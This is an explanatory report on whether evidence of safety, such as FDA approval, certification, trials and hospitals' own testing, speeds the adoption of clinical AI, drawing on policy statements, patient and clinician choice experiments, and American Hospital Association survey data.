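# Does proof of safety drive the adoption of clinical AI?

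## What do policymakers assume about safety and adoption, and how can it be tested?

Clinical AI is software that learns from data or generates text, and that clinicians use to care for patients or document that care. For example, one program marks a likely stroke on a brain scan, and another drafts a clinical note from the audio of a consultation. Governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union want hospitals to adopt these tools faster, mostly because they hope for earlier diagnosis and lower costs. Many officials think hospitals and doctors hold back because they do not trust the technology. If these officials are right, standards, certification and testing would speed up adoption, even though they may seem likely to slow it.

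### The claim and its rival

In July 2025, the White House argued in its AI Action Plan, a programme of federal measures to speed up American AI, that the bottleneck was slow uptake more than a shortage of tools, and it singled out healthcare. AGORA's archived text, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), lists causes that include "distrust or lack of understanding of the technology" and the absence of "clear governance and risk mitigation standards". As part of the remedy, the plan would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, bring companies, researchers and public bodies together to write national standards for AI in healthcare and other fields.

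The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) followed on 23 December 2025 with a request for information in the Federal Register (2025). It asked the public how it could use its powers over regulation, payment and research funding to speed the use of AI in clinical care. Two of its ten questions directly concerned proof of safety. HHS asked which ways of evaluating a tool, before and after launch, deserve federal support, and how it could help private accreditation and certification. It also asked more open questions, such as who in a hospital really decides on AI and where tools have fallen short.

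HHS reported back at an online event on 25 June 2026 (HHS, *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI*, 2026). Arman Sharma, from the Secretary's office, said the replies had raised three needs: coordination between agencies, help with putting tools into practice, and better evaluation and benchmarks, so that people can tell a good tool from a bad one. Meeting those needs would establish trust, Sharma said, and "trust in this technology is the only thing" that would lead to responsible and effective adoption. Haider Warraich, a cardiologist at ARPA-H, the department's agency for ambitious health research, made a narrower argument about an AI agent his programme funds, which would manage heart failure and even change prescriptions. Making it safe is "critical to ensuring its adoption", he said, because clinicians will worry about anything so powerful. The programme therefore also funds a second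 layer of technology to help people supervise the agent after launch.

British and European officials speak in similar terms. When an expert commission on AI in healthcare reported in September 2026, Lawrence Tallon, head of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), called for a framework that "accelerates safe adoption, protects patients and commands public and professional confidence" (MHRA, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). The European Commission says the EU's AI Act gives companies legal certainty "while building trust among patients and healthcare professionals".

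The rival view is that rules and paperwork slow adoption. The White House takes both views in *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan lists "a complex regulatory landscape" among the reasons for slow uptake in healthcare, and its section on red tape warns that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It also puts removing red tape and enabling adoption under the same pillar. European policymakers are similarly split. According to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*, the European Commission's own review of EU medical device law found that the rules made devices safer, but "at the expense of high and often disproportionate compliance costs and delays". The Commission proposed to loosen them, although the law firm Gleiss Lutz reported that EU lawmakers refused in May 2026 to take medical devices out of the main part of the AI Act. In Britain,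 according to Neowin's *UK launches National Commission to accelerate NHS access to AI*, the commission's first tasks included a review of tools that regulatory uncertainty was holding back.

A government can consistently hold both views up to a point. A vague rule may deter companies and also fail to reassure doctors, in which case a clearer rule helps with both problems. But the views predict different effects when a government adds a new requirement. The trust view predicts that hospitals will buy more, while the paperwork view predicts that fewer products will reach them, and later. Both effects could easily occur together, since one acts on buyers and the other on sellers, so a rise or fall in total sales would not show which mechanism is real.

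Neither view covers everything that slows adoption in hospitals. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) lists limited trust among health professionals alongside poor data, uneven computer systems and missing skills. The Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in healthcare* adds the finances of public hospitals and the difficulty of fitting a tool into existing work. The American Medical Association (2025) agreed that distrust "can significantly hinder" adoption, but called liability a top issue for physicians, who fear having to answer for a machine's mistake. Sharma himself said, shortly before his remark about trust, that an "implementation gap" would remain even with the best possible regulation and payment, which is hard to reconcile with trust being the only obstacle.

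Officials support the trust view mostly with evidence about attitudes. The British commission heard from more than 12,000 people over a year, and its research partner ran workshops with 78 members of the public. People were open to AI in their care if it was safe, humans oversaw it, and patients knew when clinicians used it. This is good evidence of what the public wants from a regulator but much weaker evidence about uptake, because patients do not choose a hospital's software and people face no consequences for their answers in a consultation.

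### What counts as proof of safety

Clinical decision support is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient. Some of it is AI, such as a model that learned from old records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A warning that two drugs interact is also decision support, but it usually comes from a fixed rule rather than AI. A program that drafts notes uses AI but gives no advice, so it falls outside decision support. Rule-based alerts matter here because hospitals have used them for far longer than AI, and much of what researchers know about how clinicians respond to a computer's advice comes from them.

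Safety assurance is evidence, offered to others, that a tool is acceptably safe. Assurance is neither necessary for a tool to be safe nor enough to guarantee that it is. Five kinds of assurance matter for clinical AI, and they provide evidence about quite different things.

Clearance is permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to market a device. The FDA usually grants it because the maker has shown that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A buyer learns that the regulator considers the new tool about as safe and effective as an older one with the same purpose, but not whether patients do better with either tool or how the new one will perform on the hospital's own scanner. Some clinical AI needs no clearance because the law does not treat it as a medical device. In the Federal Register, HHS asked specifically about methods for evaluating these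 non-device tools.

In certification, an independent body confirms that a product or organisation meets a written standard. Under EU law, many medical devices need a certificate from a notified body, an assessor designated by a national government. A certificate's value depends on the standard behind it. If the standard mainly covers documentation, the certificate mainly shows that the documents exist. OECD's *AI in healthcare* proposes a public EU register of healthcare AI that carries the CE mark, the sign that a product conforms to EU law. The register would add summaries of each tool's training data and clinical validation, to improve "transparency, market confidence and clinical uptake". This suggests that the CE mark alone does not give hospitals all the information they need.

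Trial evidence comes from comparing patients or clinicians who have the tool with others who do not. It is the best of the five at showing that a tool improves care, or at least does not worsen it. At the June event Mark Atalla, a deputy national coordinator for health IT, cited a study in which an AI-led programme for people with prediabetes did no worse than one led by human coaches. Such a result applies to the version tested and to people like those who took part. Developers may have updated the tool since, and a trial large enough to measure an average benefit may be too small to catch a rare harm.

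Local evaluation is a hospital's own test of a tool on its own patients' data. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from Cambridge University's AI initiative ai@cam, says that asking whether a model is safe is necessary but not enough, and that a hospital must also ask whether it is being used safely "here, by these people, for this purpose". A local test on stored records answers only part of that question. It can show how often the tool would have been right about last year's patients, but not how a tired nurse will respond to a warning.

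Monitoring tracks a tool after launch. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, told the HHS event that clinical AI tools often "behave very differently" once on the market. The British commission wants continuous monitoring throughout a device's working life in place of a single approval, and it wants new models to start under close supervision before they get fuller authorisation. Monitoring can catch a decline that earlier checks missed. But it can't begin until a hospital starts using the tool, so it can do little to persuade the first customer beyond the promise of future monitoring.

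### Four links from assurance to changed care

For proof of safety to change what happens to patients, four things have to go right in order:

1. Assurance changes belief. The people who matter see the evidence, understand it, and did not already hold the view it supports.
2. Belief changes the purchase. This can fail if the doctors who are persuaded have no say over the budget, or if the hospital cannot recover the cost.
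3. The purchase leads to use. Clinicians have to open the tool, and it has to appear at a moment when it is some help.
4. Use leads to action on the advice. Clinicians may read a recommendation and carry on as before.

Official statements tend to use the word "adoption" for several different things. Adoption itself is a hospital's or clinician's decision to start using a tool, which is separate from how often they use it afterwards. Reliance means acting on the tool's advice, whether or not the advice is right. An override is when a clinician dismisses an alert and carries on.

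Thomas Keane, the National Coordinator for Health IT, opened the June event with a story that shows the difference between adoption, use and reliance. He was reading stroke scans at a Philadelphia hospital with software that marks suspected strokes and calculates blood flow. In under a minute he found a clot in a vessel one to two millimetres wide and called in the stroke team. The hospital had adopted the software, and Keane used it. If a marked area led him to the clot, he also relied on it. If he spotted the clot unaided while the software was running, any record of adoption and use would be the same, but the software would have changed nothing for that patient.

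High reliance can also be a problem, because a clinician who accepts every suggestion will accept the wrong ones too. ai@cam warns that keeping a "human in the loop" can become a formality, in which a person answers for a decision the system has in practice already made.

The rates at each link also multiply, so a gain at the first link alone shrinks by the time it reaches patients. In an invented example, a new certificate raises the share of hospitals that buy a tool from 40% to 60%. Clinicians in those hospitals open it for 30% of suitable patients and act on its advice in 20% of those cases, and the certificate changes neither rate. The share of suitable patients whose care the tool affects rises from 2.4% (0.40 × 0.30 × 0.20) to 3.6%. The number of buyers has grown by half, but care has changed for only about one more suitable patient in a hundred. The gain would be larger if the certificate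 also made clinicians more willing to open the tool or follow its advice, so each link needs to be measured separately.

### What a fair test would compare

Finding that hospitals that test their AI tools also use more of them would be weak evidence that proof of safety drives adoption, because rich hospitals tend to do more of both. They have the data scientists to run the tests and the money to buy the products.

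A made-up example with 100 rich hospitals and 100 poor ones shows how misleading this can be. Of the rich hospitals, 80 run tests and 80% use the tool. Of the poor hospitals, 20 run tests and 20% use the tool. Within each group, hospitals that test and hospitals that don't are equally likely to use the tool, so testing has no effect. Yet 68 of the 100 hospitals that test use it (64 rich and 4 poor), compared with 32 of the 100 that don't test (16 rich and 16 poor). The gap disappears among hospitals of similar wealth. Researchers can adjust for income and size, but they have a harder time adjusting for things nobody recorded, such as a head of IT who pushes for both testing and buying.

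Evidence of safety can also come after adoption. Hospitals can only monitor tools they already use, so monitoring will be associated with use even if it doesn't encourage adoption. Companies may also pay for trials of products that already sell. The opposite bias arises when a hospital tests a tool, finds it inadequate and drops it. A survey will count that hospital as one without the tool, which makes testing look like an obstacle to adoption even though it correctly led the hospital to reject the tool.

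A fair test would hold the tool constant and vary only the evidence about it. Ideally, researchers would offer one product to many hospitals at the same price and with the same technical set-up, and show the certificate or trial result to a random half. They would then measure how many hospitals buy the tool, how often clinicians open it and how often they act on it. Hospitals buy software slowly and for many reasons at once, so such experiments are more practical with individual clinicians or patients. Asking people to choose between described tools that differ only in their safety label isolates the label's effect on belief, but their choices have no consequences. For purchases, better evidence comes from rules that start to apply to some tools or regions and not to others, because researchers can compare the change in each group over the same period.

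Any comparison that tests the trust view has to control for payment, the policy lever least related to trust. HHS can change its requirements for a tool and its payment for that tool in the same year. If use then rises, the department could attribute to trust an increase that payment caused. The June event covered regulation and research but not payment.

Even clear evidence that assurance speeds adoption would not by itself make assurance a success, because only good tools are worth adopting. Suppose that 30 of 100 tools on the market are unsafe, and that hospitals, unable to tell which are which, buy half of each kind. They end up with 35 safe tools and 15 unsafe ones. Now suppose that a test passes every safe tool and fails every unsafe one, and that hospitals, reassured, buy 60% of the tools that pass. They would then own 42 safe tools and no unsafe ones. Patients would be better off,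 but an official who counted only purchases would record a failure, because total adoption would have fallen from 50 tools to 42.

A certificate that every applicant receives could also raise sales by reassuring buyers without giving them any information. Judged by adoption alone, it would look better than a stricter policy. A fair test therefore has to track whether any tools fail and what happens to those that do. The AMA had this risk in mind when it answered the White House's call for a "try-first" culture in American industry. It asked the government to limit that approach to testing environments, saying the risks to patients in real care were too great.

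## Does a safety label change what patients and clinicians choose?

In surveys that describe two AI tools and mark only one as approved by a regulator, more members of the public choose the approved tool. In two recent American experiments, approval raised the chance that someone would choose a tool by 11 and 13 percentage points. Accuracy and a doctor's involvement usually had a larger effect. Experiments with clinicians have mostly tested accuracy, speed and price and left approval out, so there is much less evidence on how a safety label affects their choices.

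### How a choice experiment works

Carmona Clavijo and colleagues, in *Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval* (2026), gave 982 US adults a scenario in which a doctor uses an AI tool to look for diabetic eye disease, and 67% rated FDA approval of the tool as fairly or very important. But someone can call approval, accuracy and privacy all important without revealing which they would give up.

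A discrete choice experiment, also known as a conjoint experiment, forces people to make that trade. Researchers invent pairs of products, describe each product by the same short list of features with the details varied at random, and ask people to pick one product from each of several pairs. Because approval labels are assigned at random, the labelled products are on average as accurate, and as good in every other way, as the unlabelled ones. If people still choose them more often, the label must be the cause. The difference between how often people choose labelled and unlabelled products is the label's average marginal component effect, which is the change it makes to the chance that someone chooses a product, averaged over all the combinations of other features.

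### What patients chose

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with 3,000 US adults in December 2024. Respondents imagined visiting a clinic with a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies, where a booth would photograph it and an AI model would give an initial diagnosis. Each respondent saw six pairs of visits, all at the same cost, chose one from each pair, and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis. The visits differed in six features: the AI's accuracy, its training data, whether a clinician was present, and whether the AI had FDA approval, Mayo Clinic certification or local hospital certification. The Mayo Clinic, a famous American hospital group, stood in for the national testing laboratories that the FDA and others have proposed.

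| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in chance of choosing the visit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
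| AI trained on representative US data | No information on data | +11.9 |
| FDA approval | No approval | +11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No certification | +11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No certification | +7.8 |
| AI trained on mostly white, male and wealthy patients | No information on data | No significant change |

The trust ratings followed nearly the same pattern. Each visit had an even chance of FDA approval, so the 11-point effect means that when only one of the two visits was approved, people chose it about 61% of the time. In the other 39% or so, something else on the list led them to choose the unapproved visit.

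Bracic and colleagues note that above-specialist accuracy mattered nearly three times as much as FDA approval. That ratio depends heavily on the baseline, an AI less accurate than a general practitioner, which few hospitals would knowingly install. Improving an AI's accuracy from a general practitioner's level to above a specialist's adds only 13.4 points, little more than FDA approval does.

When people can take an AI system's competence for granted, a check on the system can matter more to them than extra accuracy. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) reports a Danish experiment in which 1,027 adults chose between hospital AI systems. The researchers assumed that no hospital would bring in a system worse than a doctor, so the performance options ran from "equally good" to "significantly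 better". They measured each feature's weight as the gap in appeal between its best and worst versions, as a share of the total for all features. Performance had under 7% of the weight, while testing for biased decisions, the nearest thing in the list to a safety check, had 15%. A doctor's responsibility for the final decision had 47%, and an explanation of the decision had 27%.

The rash experiment may also understate the value of a label. Respondents were told how accurate each AI was, and the experiment measured the label's effect on top of that information. Real patients rarely get an accuracy figure, so a label may matter more to them because they may treat approval as a sign that the tool works. Several labels might also have a larger effect than one. If the effects of FDA, Mayo Clinic and local certification added up, their combined effect would be 30 points, about as large as that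 of the best accuracy. Bracic and colleagues did not estimate the effects of combinations, and a second certificate could easily add less than the first.

### Which kinds of assurance patients notice

In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026), Zhu, Stroud and colleagues tested a wider range of safety information on 340 US patients from a registry of research volunteers. Participants imagined that their doctor had recommended a smartwatch and phone app that uses AI to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. They compared 16 pairs of information labels for such a device, saying for each pair which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use.

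| Information on the label | Change in chance of trusting the device (points) | Change in chance of using it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval (stated, not omitted) | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| High accuracy (not low) | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| Oversight by a doctor or other provider (stated, not omitted) | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| Benefit over usual care (stated, not omitted) | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Data sharing only if the patient opts in (not unless they opt out) | +9.0 | +10.9 |
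| Endorsement by medical experts (stated, not omitted) | +7.3 | +9.0 |
| External validation (not internal) | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Proactive safety audits (not reactive) | No significant change | No significant change |

Approval raised trust more than any other feature did, but it ranked fourth for willingness to use the device, where the top four were too close for their order to be certain. It added 19 points to trust and only 13 to willingness to use, so even in a survey, some of the added trust did not lead to willingness to use the device.

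The results at the bottom of the table fit poorly with the idea that better safety work wins people over. External validation, which tests a model on patients from outside the group its developers used, is one of the main ways to find out whether it will work elsewhere, but it barely changed patients' choices. Whether the company audited its device proactively or reactively made no detectable difference. Both versions of the label promised an audit, so this result doesn't show that patients are indifferent to audits. Zhu and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "device will be audited" may have reassured everyone equally, particularly since a doctor had already recommended the device.

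The rash experiment shows a similar pattern. Local certification added 8 points, compared with 11 for FDA approval, although a local test is the better guide to how a tool works on a hospital's own patients. Respondents probably reacted to names they knew. If so, the Mayo Clinic result likely overstates the effect of a label from a new, unfamiliar national laboratory. The FDA result may also be too high, because both American teams asked about "approval", while most AI devices reach the market through clearance, which has a lower standard.

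Zhu and colleagues also showed participants four labels one at a time, which is closer to how patients encounter a device. Approval raised the odds of a higher rating for intention to use by 73%, compared with 59% for high accuracy and 47% for a doctor's oversight. It also lowered the odds of greater doubt about the device by 39% and of a stronger wish for a second opinion by 37%, though a weaker wish for a second opinion is good only if the device is right.

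Approval seems to have the most effect on people who are already at ease with medicine. It raised willingness to use the device by 20 points among participants with high health literacy, who read medical information easily, and by 6 points among those with low literacy. The increase was 19 points for people who had had a check-up in the past year and 4 for everyone else. Carmona Clavijo and colleagues expected people who were comfortable with AI to care less about FDA approval, but found that they cared more. Republicans, Black respondents and Hispanic respondents were less likely than Democrats and white respondents to call it important. A policy that relies on federal approval to persuade doubtful people may therefore reach mainly those who needed little persuading. The 13-point effect in the smartwatch experiment may also overstate the effect on the wider public, since 78% of that sample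 had at least a bachelor's degree. In the rash experiment, which had a broader sample with 38% holding a four-year degree or more, the effect was still 11 points.

### What clinicians look for

Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (2026), reviewed 27 choice studies on AI in healthcare, including seven with health professionals. Across all groups, effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of 30 settings. Patients and the public also cared about cost, while clinicians cared about response time and how they would interact with the tool. For decision support, ease of use and similar features came first in four of seven settings.

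Researchers have rarely compared effectiveness with a safety label directly, so this evidence does not settle which matters more. Only three of the 27 studies included a feature that Zhang and colleagues classed as governance. In the smartwatch experiment, governance mattered most. In another, with 533 Australians considering AI in radiotherapy, effectiveness mattered most. The third, the only one with clinicians, involved 109 Dutch trauma surgeons, who cared most about how a decision support app presented its information. Governance ranked between their most and least important features.

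Doctors who order a test may see AI differently from those who interpret it. Effectiveness again mattered most to 91 US primary care providers, who refer women for breast screening, in an experiment summarised in the review. The options also varied in the evidence behind the AI, the involvement of a radiologist and the diversity of the training data. *Radiologist preferences for artificial intelligence-based decision support during screening mammography interpretation* (2022), by Nathaniel Hendrix and colleagues, covered 66 radiologists, who read the scans. According to Zhang and colleagues, they also put effectiveness first, ahead of speed and presentation. They wanted a balance between catching cancers and avoiding false alarms, as Allegretto reported in *Breast radiologists interested in using AI, but with a catch*, and they preferred to see the AI's marks only after reading the scan themselves.

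German radiologists weighed things differently. von Wedel and Hagist (2022), in *Physicians' preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools*, asked 114 of them to make ten choices between two AI tools and buying nothing. The tools varied in maker, purpose, quality, time saved and price per scan. Von Wedel and Hagist gave each feature a score and added the scores up to get a tool's utility, *U*. In their model, the chance that a radiologist picks the tool over buying nothing is

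*P* = e^*U* / (e^*U* + e^*U₀*),

where *U₀* is the utility of buying nothing, which they estimated at −1.45. The least attractive tool cost €9 a scan, made scanning 10% faster and left quality the same. Its utility was −2.57, which gives it a 25% chance. Improving one feature at a time shows what each is worth:

- Better quality raises the chance to about 35%.
- A 50% time saving raises it to about 43%.
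- A cut in price from €9 to €3 raises it to 46%.

Leaving price aside, time savings carried 38% of the weight in the radiologists' choices and quality 22%. They valued going from a 10% to a 50% time saving at about €5.16 a scan, and better quality at about €3. In most cases, "better quality" meant an AI that found anomalies they would have missed even after a long look. Their preferences may reflect their working conditions rather than indifference to patients. They averaged 43 reports a day, and about three-quarters worked in outpatient practice, where German insurers pay by volume and reward higher quality very little. They were also volunteers from professional mailing lists, and 46% already used AI, so they may have been keener on it than most of their colleagues.

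Von Wedel and Hagist did not vary approval or certification, so their experiment can't show that speed matters more than a safety label. They removed "worse quality" from the options after radiologists in early interviews avoided every tool that had it. The radiologists may have treated adequate quality as a minimum requirement and then chosen based on time and money. Approval could plausibly work the same way, with radiologists rejecting tools that lack it but not using it to choose among approved tools.

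### From a survey to a clinic

The evidence for the label effect is better than the usual evidence about trust in AI because it comes from randomised comparisons, and the effect appeared in two American samples recruited in different ways, for two quite different uses of AI. These results show that regulatory approval affects what people say they would choose.

We don't yet know whether patients and clinicians would choose the same way in real life. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which choice experiments correctly predicted more than 93% of choices, but none of the 27 studies of AI compared stated choices with real ones. Zhu and colleagues argue that testing labels on a real device would mean deceiving patients, for example by giving them different accuracy figures for the same product. This is a good objection to testing accuracy labels but a much weaker one to testing approval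 labels, because a clinic could truthfully tell a random half of its patients that a device has been cleared, not mention clearance to the rest, and count how many in each group agreed to use it.

Neither American choice task let people turn AI down. In the rash experiment, respondents had to pick one of two visits, both involving AI. The results therefore show which AI people prefer, and are only indirect evidence of whether a label would persuade someone who would rather have none. The one-at-a-time ratings in the smartwatch study address that question more directly, but about 72% of them were already "somewhat likely" or "very likely" to use the device, which leaves limited room for a label to help.

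Patients seldom choose a hospital's software, and Bracic and colleagues point out that clinics rarely tell them about an AI's approval, training data or accuracy. Even patients who strongly prefer a tool with a safety label can therefore rarely act on that preference. Their preferences could still influence a hospital indirectly if managers expected patients to refuse an uncertified tool or go elsewhere, but the experiments did not test that. The inference from preference to behaviour is safest for products like the smartwatch, which people buy for themselves and whose packaging they may read.

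Even a hospital buyer who looks for the label may learn little from it. The experiments compared tools that had approval with tools that lacked it, but a US hospital choosing between two stroke-detection programs will normally find that the FDA has cleared both, because the makers could not lawfully market them otherwise. Clearance then gives the hospital no reason to prefer one program and no new reason to buy either. A label can help buyers choose between products only where approval is optional or varies, as with the many AI tools that the law does not treat as medical devices.

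## Do hospitals that test AI adopt it faster?

Managers choose a hospital's software, so whether belief in a tool leads to its purchase depends mainly on them. The best evidence on their choices is a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association (AHA), the main trade body for US hospitals. In 2024, hospitals that tested most of their existing AI tools on their own patients' data were much more likely than others to be using generative AI or planning to start within a year. But hospitals that did every kind of testing the survey covered were more often still at the planning stage than hospitals that did only one kind. Which company supplied a hospital's record system predicted adoption about as strongly as testing did.

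### Adoption and testing since 2023

The AHA sends a questionnaire on information technology to the chief executive of each US hospital, and whoever knows most about the hospital's computer systems fills it in. Between 51% and 58% of non-federal acute care hospitals replied each year from 2023 to 2025. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that small, rural and independent hospitals reply less often, so researchers give their replies more weight. The weights correct for traits such as size and location but not for enthusiasm about AI, which may make a hospital more likely to reply.

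The questions cover two kinds of AI. Predictive AI estimates the chance of an event such as sepsis, a fall or a missed appointment, and the AHA's definition includes older statistical scores as well as machine learning. Generative AI mostly writes text. Its most common use in hospitals is the ambient scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Hospitals also report what share of their predictive models they have evaluated on their own data for accuracy, for bias between patient groups, and after launch. These three questions are the closest thing to a national measure of local evaluation.

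Many of the figures cover only AI that works inside the electronic health record (EHR), a hospital's main patient record system. A dash in the table means the studies discussed here give no figure.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals using predictive AI in the EHR | 66% | 71% | 57% (question changed) |
| Hospitals using generative AI in the EHR | – | 31.5% | 61% |
| Hospitals using any AI, in or outside the EHR | – | – | 81% |
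| Predictive AI users that test most or all models for accuracy | 63% | 71% | – |
| Predictive AI users that test most or all models for bias | 44% | 57% | – |
| Predictive AI users that monitor most or all models after launch | – | 58% | – |

The figures on predictive AI and testing for 2023 and 2024 come from a September 2025 brief by ONC, the federal office that coordinates health IT. Among hospitals using predictive AI, the share that tested at least a few models for accuracy rose only from 80% to 82%, while the share that tested most or all of them grew more.

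The share of hospitals using generative AI in the EHR then nearly doubled, from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, October 2026) reported that 81% of hospitals used some AI in 2025 and 77% used generative AI. It describes the 77% as more than double the 2024 rate, which overstates the growth because the 2024 figure counted only generative AI in the EHR.

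The apparent decline in predictive AI in the EHR, from 71% to 57%, is probably due to a change in the survey questions. In 2025 the AHA asked separately about tools inside and outside the EHR, and 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in at least one of these categories. The new wording may also have moved some generative tools out of the EHR category, in which case generative AI grew slightly faster than the like-for-like figures suggest.

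Nobody can yet compare this jump with a matching figure for testing. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) included questions on whether hospitals had tested their generative tools for accuracy and bias and monitored them after launch. However, Richwine and colleagues analysed only adoption, the source of the tools and their uses. The American Hospital Association's *2026 AHA Information Technology IT Survey* (2026) repeats the testing questions and adds one about agentic AI, which completes tasks on its own. The most detailed evidence on testing and adoption still comes from 2024.

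### What testing predicted in 2024

Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, studied 2,174 hospitals that answered the AI questions in 2024. They sorted the hospitals into three groups:

- Early adopters (31.5%) already used generative AI in their EHR.
- Fast followers (24.7%) planned to start within a year.
- Delayed adopters (43.7%) were all the rest. Most had no plans, some planned to start within five years, and 5% of all hospitals did not know whether they used it.

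For each hospital that used predictive models, the researchers counted how many of three kinds of evaluation (accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch) it applied to most or all of those models.

| Kinds of evaluation | Share of predictive model users | Early adopters | Fast followers | Delayed adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| One | 10% | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| Two | 11% | 55% | 21% | 24% |
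| All three | 47% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

More than half of the hospitals that did no such evaluation were delayed adopters, compared with about a fifth of each group that did one, two or all three kinds. Hospitals that did all three had the lowest share, at 19.6%, but the margins of error are too wide to show a difference from hospitals that did one or two. When Everson and colleagues compared hospitals with similar size, ownership, finances, EHR supplier and experience with predictive AI, those that did one kind of evaluation were still 23.3 percentage points more likely than those that did none to be using generative AI or planning to within a year.

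However, hospitals that tested more did not start using AI earlier. Among hospitals that were using generative AI or planning to, 78% of those with one kind of evaluation had already started (61.1 out of 78.7), compared with 50% of those with all three (40.2 out of 80.4). After adjustment, the 28-point gap shrinks to 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 19.6). Hospitals with all three kinds of evaluation were therefore somewhat later to start than those with one, but they were no less likely to be using generative AI or planning to.

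Everson and colleagues suggest that the fast followers include two kinds of hospital. Some had little experience of evaluating AI. Others had the skills to install generative AI but wanted more evidence that it worked, which fits their record of testing everything. The second group is close to what the trust view predicts, since better evidence would lead these cautious hospitals to adopt sooner.

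Ownership may instead explain part of the pattern. ONC found that for-profit hospitals tested the most in 2024, when 83% of those with predictive AI checked most or all of their models for accuracy and the same share did so for bias. Only 6.5% of for-profit hospitals were early adopters of generative AI, but 51% were fast followers. They therefore add to the number of hospitals in the "all three" row that were still planning to adopt it. The 12.1-point figure is adjusted for ownership, which is probably one reason it is so much smaller than the raw gap.

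Hospital groups often make one decision for all their members, which ONC noted caused part of the large swings in its figures. Sixty-nine per cent of hospitals belonged to a group in 2024, so the survey covers far fewer than 2,174 independent decisions, and the published interval around the 12.1 points may be too narrow.

The delay seems to have been short. In 2024, 56% of hospitals were using generative AI in their EHR or planning to, and by 2025, 61% were using it. If the two years' samples are comparable, at least some of the delayed group must have adopted it too. For-profit hospitals also seem to have mostly caught up. In 2024 they were 23.6 points less likely than similar non-profit hospitals to be early adopters rather than fast followers. In the 2025 data, which also count generative AI outside the EHR, the adjusted gap in use was only about six points. No study has followed the same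 hospitals from one year to the next, which would show whether the heavy testers of 2024 carried out their plans.

### What the testing questions leave out

The main limit of this evidence is that hospitals reported on testing of their older predictive tools, while the adoption figures concern generative AI. A hospital that has checked its sepsis model has not learned whether an AI scribe invents symptoms. Its record of testing is better read as a sign that it has data staff, a committee and a habit of checking, all of which would help it install any new tool. The survey therefore tests whether hospitals with a capacity for safety work adopt more generative AI, not whether evidence about a particular product leads a hospital to buy it.

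Hospitals also did not report what their tests found. If proof of safety drives adoption, good results should encourage a hospital to adopt AI and bad results should discourage it, but these data don't separate hospitals whose models passed from those whose models failed.

The way researchers count testing may also make heavy users of AI look careless. Researchers count a hospital as testing its AI only if it evaluates "most" or "all" of its models. A hospital with one model qualifies with a single test, while a hospital that tests eight of its 20 models counts as testing none. Hospitals that are eager to adopt AI will tend to have more models, which makes the threshold harder to reach. This could produce some of the apparent link between lighter testing and earlier adoption, even if these hospitals do more testing in total.

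It is also unclear what hospitals count as evaluation. In 2024, between 15% and 21% of those using predictive AI answered "don't know" to each testing question. *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Poon, Lemak and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 17% of large non-profit health systems in another 2024 survey always measured effects on health equity when judging an AI tool. Measuring equity is a wider task than checking a model for bias, so this figure and the 57% for bias checks can both be right, but the gap suggests that some of the bias checks were fairly light.

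Finally, each hospital reported its testing and its adoption at the same time, so the data cannot show which came first. The measure of adoption is also coarse, because a hospital with an AI scribe in one clinic counts the same as one that uses generative AI on every ward.

### Suppliers, hospital groups and money

Three analyses of the AHA data estimate how other hospital traits relate to adoption. Each gives the difference in the chance of adoption between hospitals that differ in one trait but are similar on the others in the model.

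| Trait | Machine learning or other predictive models, 2023–24 (Huang and colleagues) | Generative AI in use or planned within a year, 2024 (Everson and colleagues) | Generative AI in use, 2025 (Richwine and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading EHR supplier | +20.6 points | +21.9 points (Epic compared with Oracle) | +20.2 points |
| Member of a hospital group | +26.8 points | No significant difference | +16.3 points |
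| 400 or more beds (compared with under 100) | +15.2 points | No significant difference | +8.6 points |
| Top fifth for operating margin | Not in the model | +5.2 points | +10.6 points |

A hospital's EHR supplier is the most consistent predictor of adoption. Epic, the largest EHR company in the US, supplies just over half of hospitals. In 2024, 49% of its customers already used generative AI in the EHR, compared with 16% of Oracle's and 14% of Meditech's. Supplier and testing predicted about equally well whether a hospital would use generative AI soon. Epic customers were 21.9 points more likely to do so than Oracle customers, and hospitals that did one kind of evaluation were 23.3 points more likely than those that did none. Hospitals that got predictive AI from their EHR supplier were 22.4 points more likely to be using generative AI already than to be planning it, whereas hospitals that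 tested thoroughly were more likely to be planning it.

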